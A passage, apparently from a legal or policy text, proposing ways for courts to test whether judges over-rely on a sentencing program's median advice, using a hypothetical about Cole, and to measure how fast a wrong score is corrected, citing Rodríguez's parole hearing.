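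Another test varies the advice and keeps the file the same. Suppose one group of judges reads Cole's file with a median of fourteen months and a similar group reads it with a median of twenty-four. If their average sentences are twenty and twenty-five months, a ten-month difference in the advice produced a five-month difference in the sentence, so the judges gave the advice a weight of about one half. That weight alone doesn't prove they lack control, because good advice deserves some weight. The court should then repeat the test after adding to the file a fact the program did not have, that a gang had threatened Cole's sister. Judges who are really deciding the case should give the median much less weight this time. If they still give it one half, they are following the advice even where they have good reason not to.

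A court can also measure how long it takes to correct a mistake after someone points it out. Rodríguez knew which answer was wrong but still faced the board with the old score. If the board could have entered the right answer and gotten a new score before his hearing, he would not have needed to compare forms with other prisoners.
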